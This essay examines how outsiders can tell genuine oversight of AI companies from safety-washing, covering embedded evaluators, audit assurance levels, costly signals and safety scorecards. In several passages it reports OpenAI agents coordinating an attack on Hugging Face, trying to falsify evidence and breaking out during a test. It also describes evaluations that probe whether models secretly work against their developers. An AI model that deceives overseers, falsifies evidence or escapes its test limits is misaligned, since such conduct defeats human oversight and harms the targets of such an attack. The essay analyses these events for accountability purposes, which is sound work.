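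OpenAI let outsiders publish a detailed account of hundreds of its agents cooperating in a crime and trying to falsify the evidence. OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' message board at a security conference, but the investigators added a great deal and corrected the common view of the motive. One investigator then called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. All of this counts against the view that OpenAI was safety-washing, because a company seeking only protection from criticism would have wanted a report with little in it.

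METR's assessment is weaker evidence about how OpenAI had run its tests. The seven questions concerned what the agents did, not why managers had let them run without proper monitoring. Before publishing its report, METR had called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. OpenAI's own technical report was also outside the scope, and Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication. OpenAI accurately wrote in it that their assessment had informed its analysis, but a hurried reader could assume that METR had vouched for the company's whole account.

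### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give teams of outsiders "employee-like access" to verify that the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do so without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These teams became known as embedded evaluators because they work inside the company for weeks or months instead of receiving a finished model. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed a bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. A company that only wanted to deflect criticism would have less reason to support a duty it could not later drop.

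Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wanted agreed measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. She warned that without these, the evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise".

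Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. The board-committee term adds little at OpenAI, which already had its Safety and Security Committee, but it could matter more at a company without one.

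### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger September promise of "employee-like access", which these agreements do not meet. Someone who remembers that promise and hears that four evaluators are now working inside the company could easily think OpenAI had kept it.

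Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults work. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying models' internal workings, will use them to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

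| Assessor | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Not covered in press reports | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Samples of the model at stages of one training run, with records of its behaviour and of the monitoring | METR's policy is to take none; it has accepted free use of models | Terms not covered in press reports |
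| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | None; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | One report under Transluce's editorial control, without redacted material or any results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not covered in press reports | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

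None of the four has announced a right to delay a release. Transluce comes closest, because it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain its limits publicly essential to the deal. Such rights make it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow test as a broad endorsement, at least to people who read the reports.

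The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results on any internal-only model, though it may study at least one. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, the Safety and Security Committee would learn of it but the public would not. METR's August report, by contrast, described the behaviour of such a model in detail.

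Critics thought the announcement fell well short of the September pledge. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging system OpenAI's staff use, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She added that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees, who can tell outsiders what they are missing. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantial conversation. An employee worried about her job might not contact Apollo at all, particularly after OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR's investigation.

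Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor. It also reported OpenAI's admission that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites are public.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI has also published rules on resolving disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cautious start is reasonable for a company that had recently been trying to trace a leak, and Transluce says both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027. The November terms will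 look like a trial if that assessment gives assessors wider access, but the case that this is safety-washing will be much stronger if OpenAI keeps citing the pilots without widening them.

Unlike the others, Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI rather than reporting on it. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, so it has little need to please the company. The work may well make models safer, but OpenAI would overstate how much outside scrutiny it gets if it counted a supplier like Goodfire as a fourth independent evaluator.

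### What Anthropic, Google and others had done

TecnoAndroid credited Anthropic with the idea of embedding evaluators and said OpenAI was apparently the first to do it. Anthropic has a good claim to have done it earlier, because it had given METR's staff much the same access as employees, except to model architectures. In early November METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. According to NPR, the report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build better AI without people, and some critics called for new regulation. Like the August report on OpenAI, METR's report came from an evaluator that depended on the company's permission, yet it was likely to bring the company more pressure.

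An outside evaluator normally has to send its test questions to the company's computers, where staff could see them and train the next model to pass. Google DeepMind's researchers described a pilot of a technical remedy in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", as MINT Research reports. They expected this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Even with this protection, Google would still decide which models to make available and for how long.

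Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release, and Elon Musk proposed that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Competitors would have good reason to look for faults, but companies might be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models. By May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway objects that the agreements are voluntary and mostly concern national security.

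### How much assurance an audit can give

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for stating how far people should trust an audit. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposal defines an audit as rigorous checking of a company's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to confidential information. It has four AI Assurance Levels:

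- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak about a particular system.
- Level 2 requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the risks of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Level 3 takes still less for granted but is not yet feasible.
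- Level 4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The levels differ in what the auditor has to take on trust. In August, for example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it handed over were unredacted. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but a company determined to deceive them might have left out whole transcripts. They tested for this by trying to trace 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts had parts missing, so the data held only a little over 90% of that activity. Tracing the messages was a good check on the evidence they could see, but it could not reveal anything OpenAI had removed from both the transcripts and the message board records.

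Most of the November pilots seem closer to Level 1 than Level 2, since OpenAI chooses much of what the assessors see and no pilot examines the whole company. A Level 1 audit can still be useful, but it is misleading when the company presents it as ruling out deception, which no audit of an AI company can yet do.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from a company, and use standard terms so that companies cannot choose an auditor for being lenient. They warn that an audit's conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if audits became normal. That is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though many of its recommendations would restrict auditors as well as companies.

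### The FrontierMath benchmark

Companies also pay for research that outsiders use to judge their models. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that test mathematical ability rather than safety. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

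Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check.

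No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and writing hundreds of original problems is expensive, so FrontierMath needed funding. But for several weeks, readers could assume the test had no connection to the companies whose models it would rank, because a term in OpenAI's contract kept the funding secret. Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set-up or a different selection of problems, so the lower score did not prove the earlier one false. Still, Epoch published a result that embarrassed its funder, and because the funding was public by then, readers could take it into account.

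### Professors and the tobacco comparison

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined research funding across universities. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry recruited scientists to dispute the harm from secondhand smoke. The Abdallas argue that large technology companies use similar methods, funding research to look responsible, influence which questions academics ask, and find sympathetic experts.

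"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among AI researchers whose funding could be traced, 52% had received money directly from large technology companies. The figure rose to 84% when earlier funding, such as a grant during a doctorate, and past employment were included. For the 33 who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI, the figures were 58% and 97%. Academics who advise governments on AI are therefore likely to have had some financial tie to the industry. Thomas Metzinger's complaint that companies fund research to create an illusion of action is about this kind of funding.

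A financial tie does not prove that anyone's conclusions changed. The broader figures include both a student's summer job and a large grant to a professor, and it would be odd if most good computer science researchers had never worked with industry. Four leading universities may also attract more corporate money than the rest. The tobacco comparison is even weaker as a judgement of motive. Cigarette makers paid scientists to cast doubt on evidence that their product killed people, while AI companies fund much research unrelated to defending themselves, some of which exposes flaws in their own models.

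The comparison works better as a warning that funding can shape a field even if every professor stays honest. Suppose a company receives ten good proposals and funds the five that would improve its products. It has not changed anyone's results, and a reader checking one of the funded papers for bias would find nothing wrong. But the other five questions may go unstudied, and the field learns more about what the company wanted to know. The tobacco industry did some of this too, by paying for respectable work on other causes of disease.

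The need for computing power has probably made academics more dependent on companies since the Abdallas made their counts. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics rely on partnerships with companies to get what they need. A professor who has never taken a grant from an AI company may still need its chips or free use of its models, and so faces much the same difficulty as METR. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding from governments and charities. These institutes could repeat a company's safety tests without asking it for money, although they would still need permission, or a law, to study its unreleased models.

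## How outsiders can tell oversight from cover

Most of what outsiders know about an AI company's safety work comes from the company or from people who need its money or permission. But outsiders can also watch what the company does. If a company only wants cover, some acts would hurt it more than the cover would help. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

### When an act separates sincere companies from the rest

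An act distinguishes sincere companies from cover-seeking ones if it costs less than the reputational gain for a sincere company but more than that gain for a cover-seeking one. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to either kind of company, through easier hiring and gentler regulation. An advisory council costs $1 million, so both kinds set one up and an observer learns nothing from it. A committee that can block releases might cost a sincere company $10 million, because it would have held back most of the blocked models anyway. The same committee might cost a cover-seeking company $200 million in lost sales, so only the sincere company creates one. Shutting down a chatbot for a year would be too expensive for either kind, so it would be unfair to count a refusal to do so against a company.

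An expensive act does not help outsiders tell a company that wants oversight from one that wants cover if it costs both the same and both can afford it, as with a $20 million donation to university safety research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a further difficulty in its discussion of how the United States could assure rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state would give up at least as much to gain that trust as a restrained one, because it also gains the chance to dominate its rivals later. Companies may face similar incentives. If public trust prevents a law requiring safety tests, a company that skips tests saves much more than one that already tests thoroughly, so the company seeking cover might donate more.

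### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) applied the idea of costly signals to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and she says the paper led Sam Altman to try to push her out. It describes four kinds of cost, which Quek had set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). They differ in when the company incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount.

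| Kind | When the company pays | Whether later behaviour changes the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes; it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing checks on its AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes; it can recover some of the money | Research into models that people can interpret |

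A company can commit itself by making a promise that would be embarrassing to break, but the promise binds it only if people would notice the breach and care. Anthropic's pledge to pause was such a promise, and the company drew some harsh criticism for dropping it. A company that expects its customers not to care can make such promises with little risk.

Sunk costs, such as a donation or a testing facility, are weak evidence of sincerity because the company has spent the money whatever it does next. The facility may still make models safer, so observers who discount it as a signal should not dismiss its work.

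Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's main example of installment costs was Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Anthropic could not recover the revenue it lost by waiting. They considered the delay a more successful signal than the "system card" OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested it. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time and was praising a competitor, which helps explain Altman's annoyance.

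Reducible costs, which a company pays up front and recovers by keeping its promises, can be a strong signal because they fall mainly on companies that break them. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. An AI developer could similarly deposit $500 million with a trustee and get it back after two years if it had kept its testing promises. A company that meant to keep them would lose only the use of the money during that time. Patell and Guest call escrow for this purpose relatively unprecedented, and someone would still have to judge whether the company had kept its word.

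All these signals can go out of date. Patell and Guest call one cause the "power shift" problem, in which a cost that is large today becomes small compared with what the sender could later gain by breaking its word. The $500 million might restrain a start-up but not a company about to earn that much from a single launch. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) argued that promises to publish information face a similar problem, because more capable models may earn more revenue, so a company loses more if disclosure delays a release. It cited a report that Google had already broken a 2023 commitment to publish reports on all its significant new models.

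Patell and Guest's other cause is "type shift", in which the people in charge change or come to want different things. An observer who judged OpenAI sincere in July 2023 was partly judging Ilya Sutskever, who had lost his influence there by the end of the year. A commitment survives such changes better if management cannot undo it alone. For example, OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the state's consent.

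### From 40% to 77%

The observer who gave a company a 40% chance of being sincere could raise that only to 46% when it hired a famous researcher. She learns much more from an act that 50% of sincere companies would take and only 10% of cover-seeking ones. Out of 100 such companies, 20 of the 40 sincere ones take it, and so do 6 of the other 60. The chance that a company that has acted is sincere is therefore

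20 / (20 + 6) ≈ 77%.

If the company does not act, her estimate falls to 20 / (20 + 54), or about 27%. That is good reason for suspicion but well short of proof, since half of the sincere companies did not act either.

Her estimate depends heavily on the 10% figure. If 30% of cover-seeking companies would do the same thing, perhaps because it brings good publicity, her estimate rises only to 53%. Much of the disagreement about AI companies' conduct in 2026 is about how large this share is.

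In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. The company restricted it to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, The Next Web reported. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic still published a 244-page system card for the model. Holding back a model is normally expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up, so every week of delay hurts.

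But a technology insider argued in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) that Anthropic's warnings were hype that helped it corner the market. If so, the announcement worked as advertising, and a company seeking cover would gladly have made it. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can lose sales to the public while impressing large customers. An observer who cannot tell which effect was larger should use a figure closer to 30% than to 10%.

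Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as publicity. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. This is good evidence that Anthropic would accept serious consequences rather than allow those two uses, but much weaker evidence that its safety staff could stop a launch.

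OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was also costly, but it came soon after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Toner considered the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. But that distinction matters a great deal for judging sincerity, because a company that cared only about its reputation might also have paused after an embarrassing attack. Axios added that nothing guaranteed the companies would take enough time in future.

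### Seven questions and the documents that would answer them

Costly signals are evidence of a company's intentions. Whether a particular committee or evaluator can restrain the company is a separate question, and often easier to check. Paul Christiano's advice to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify also applies to these committees and evaluators.

| Question | Document that would answer it |
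|---|---|
| Can it stop a release or a training run against management's wishes? | The charter, bylaws or contract that gives it its powers |
| What must the company tell it, and can it question staff directly? | The clause on information rights, or an evaluator's access agreement |
| Who appoints its members, and who can remove them? | The bylaws or trust agreement |
| Does it have its own staff and budget? | Its accounts or, for an American charity, the parent's public tax return |
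| Must it publish what it finds, and who can edit the text? | Its terms of reference or publication agreement |
| Has it ever overruled management? | A dated log of its decisions, or sworn testimony |
| Can its members speak freely after they leave? | Their confidentiality and exit agreements |

A company could publish most of these documents without revealing anything about how its models work, though it might have to redact parts of the log.

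An overseer's powers depend on one another, so counting the favourable answers would be misleading. A committee can't use its veto against a danger that nobody has mentioned to it. An evaluator with excellent access can warn people only if its contract lets it publish or report to someone with authority. Control over removal affects every other power, because members may never say no if they expect management to replace them the first time they do.

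The next table applies the seven questions to one advisory council, OpenAI's well-being council, and one embedded evaluator, Transluce under its November 2026 agreement with OpenAI.

| Question | Safety and Security Committee | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Well-being council | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Yes for releases; not explicit for training | No; the directors it elects could | No | No; it reports to the committee, which can |
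| Access to information | The chair gets what the company's board gets; whether the committee gets a full list of incidents is **unknown** | Advance notice of some major actions; the rest is **unknown** | What OpenAI chooses to share | A handful of models, with raw reasoning and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Appointment and removal | The Foundation's board | Trustees choose their successors, but enough stockholders can change the trust | OpenAI appoints; removal terms are **unknown** | Transluce picks its staff, but OpenAI must approve them |
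| Staff and budget | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | Its own staff; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Duty to publish | None known | None known | None known | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Record of overruling management | Two formally requested delays; their length and cause are **unknown** | **Unknown** | It opposed "adult mode"; its effect is **unknown** | None yet |
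| Freedom to speak on leaving | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | It may publish what access OpenAI refused; its staff's own terms are **unknown** |

The Safety and Security Committee ranks highest on power and its record. The trust is better protected against managers who want friendlier overseers. The well-being council ranks lowest, though OpenAI never claimed the council could decide anything.

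Transluce may be most useful alongside the committee, because its findings will reach directors who otherwise depend on managers for information. This partly fills the largest gap in the committee's column, but only for models OpenAI lets Transluce study.

OpenAI and Anthropic could easily clear up several of the unknowns by stating how many people work for the committee and the trust, and by publishing the terms that bind members who leave. An unknown should not count as a "no", but it is no reason to be reassured either.

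The same questions apply to other developers. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal Safety Advisory Group, which is separate from the board's committee. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of the criticism for safety-washing partly because they have created bodies that critics can examine. A company without such bodies can hardly use them to deflect criticism, but it may also have nobody who can stop a bad launch.

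### What scorecards can show

Few people have time to read charters and contracts, so some rely on scorecards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments first announced in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company reports its safety tests. A company got a point for an item if its own published material contained enough evidence of it by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

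OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. At least ten of the 16 scored zero in this area.

The item closest to safety-washing by affiliation was whether a company empowers its "trust and safety" team, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. To earn this point, a company had to identify the team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did so, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process. Inflection scored 37% overall, while OpenAI and Anthropic failed this item despite having the two highest totals. OpenAI's 83% was therefore not evidence that its safety staff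 had power, since it earned those points on other items.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the team may have had authority that the company never described. They used only the companies' own documents. This is fair in that each company controls its score, but a company with diligent writers can outscore a more careful one that publishes less. Companies could also get some points without any effort. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies did not develop models that produce either.

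Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the commitments themselves, which were vague and came with no system for checking them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. Outsiders most need that last detail to tell whether a promise changed what a company did or only brought it publicity, but companies seldom supply it.

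The Future of Life Institute takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In governance and accountability, the category closest to the seven questions, Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers the risk of losing control of AI.

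The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

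The grades depend heavily on judgement because each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators. The institute published only the averages, so a C+ could reflect broad agreement or a mix of high and low marks. Readers should also know that the institute runs its own campaigns on AI, and that the panel included the president of Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin often criticises OpenAI, though neither fact makes the grades wrong. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

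Mistral told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company lets people download and modify its models, so it cannot monitor use as closely as a company that keeps its models on its own computers. That is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published a full safety framework or why it ignored the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to the survey either, which left the reviewers with less evidence about them.

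The index also goes out of date quickly. Its evidence ended on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and Christiano's appointment. OpenAI led on risk assessment, yet its agents broke out during a test within days of the index's publication. The reviewers had given OpenAI good advice, which was to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would have missed it.

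The institute lists ways for each company to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". Changes that take little effort are weak evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking cover could easily make them too. But some of the listed changes would be harder for such a company to accept, such as OpenAI giving up its leaders' power to overrule the advisory group. Outsiders can learn more by tracking whether companies make these harder changes from one edition to the next than by tracking the grades.

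### Mistakes in both directions

Outsiders can be too trusting, but they can also be too suspicious and attack a committee that quietly prevents harm. Confidential oversight makes both mistakes more likely. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises an article on how little the US government discloses about its pre-release evaluations of advanced models. The public would see an approval whether officials tested these models rigorously or barely looked at them.

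An unused veto is similarly ambiguous. A safety committee that has approved 20 models in a row could still be a real check. If it is, and engineers know its standards, perhaps only 2% of the models they submit would be unacceptable. The chance of 20 straight approvals would then be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A committee that approves everything would always have the same record. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the committee was a real check should therefore lower that estimate only to about 40%. Even after 100 straight approvals, the estimate should be about 12%.

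If a safety committee has never used its veto, an outsider would learn more from what happened before the models reached it. Written standards make it more believable that engineers anticipated a refusal, and OpenAI's framework still lacked them for "critical" models in September 2026. A company could also publish how many models its staff changed or withdrew while preparing for review. If that number were zero year after year, the veto would probably be having no effect on the models.

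### Careless accusations and the burden of proof

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepted that technology companies misuse the language of ethics, but warned that critics of this practice had come to treat ethics itself as a public-relations device. This discredits serious moral inquiry along with the insincere kind. The same could happen to safety work. If critics call every safety team a façade, they discredit the engineer who builds a good fraud filter as much as the adviser who never attends a meeting.

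Blanket accusations also weaken the incentive to send costly signals. The sincere company in the earlier example spent $10 million on a committee with a veto because the reputation it gained was worth $50 million. If critics dismiss the committee as safety-washing whatever its powers, that gain might drop to $5 million, and even the sincere company would have no reputational reason to create it. Companies might also stop admitting evaluators if critics scorned them as much for allowing an honest, critical report as for refusing access.

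Critics can reply that the burden of proof belongs to the party that holds the information. OpenAI knows how long its committee's two delays lasted, but outsiders can only guess. Expecting them to prove that the committee is ineffective before they complain would reward the company for its secrecy. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that companies should disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they meet their public commitments. This would benefit companies too. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers want people to trust them, and that their competitors want to know that nobody is cutting corners.

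The reply is strong but has limits. Some facts are almost impossible to prove, such as that a company has no undisclosed model in a secret data centre. Disclosing others could help attackers. How much a company's silence counts against it should depend on how easily and safely it could provide the information. OpenAI has good reasons to withhold details of its network security, but hardly any to withhold the number of days its committee delayed a model.

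Accusations are also easier to test if they leave out motives. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and argued that it had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harm. This is partly a disagreement about what safety means, and no document could settle whether the company's safety was a "veneer". The blog Tech Trenches relied mostly on dates in *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It said that a binding commitment "alive at $183 billion was gone by $380 billion", referring to Anthropic's valuation, and declined to call the company's warnings marketing. Anyone can check the dates, although the title still hints at a motive.

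In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Anthropic's staff to state in advance what evidence would make them leave. Critics and defenders of a company could likewise state what evidence would change their minds. Someone who thinks OpenAI's committee is cover might promise to withdraw the charge if the company documents a delay of at least a month that led it to change a model. Someone who trusts the committee might agree to reconsider if OpenAI has published no such case by the end of 2027.
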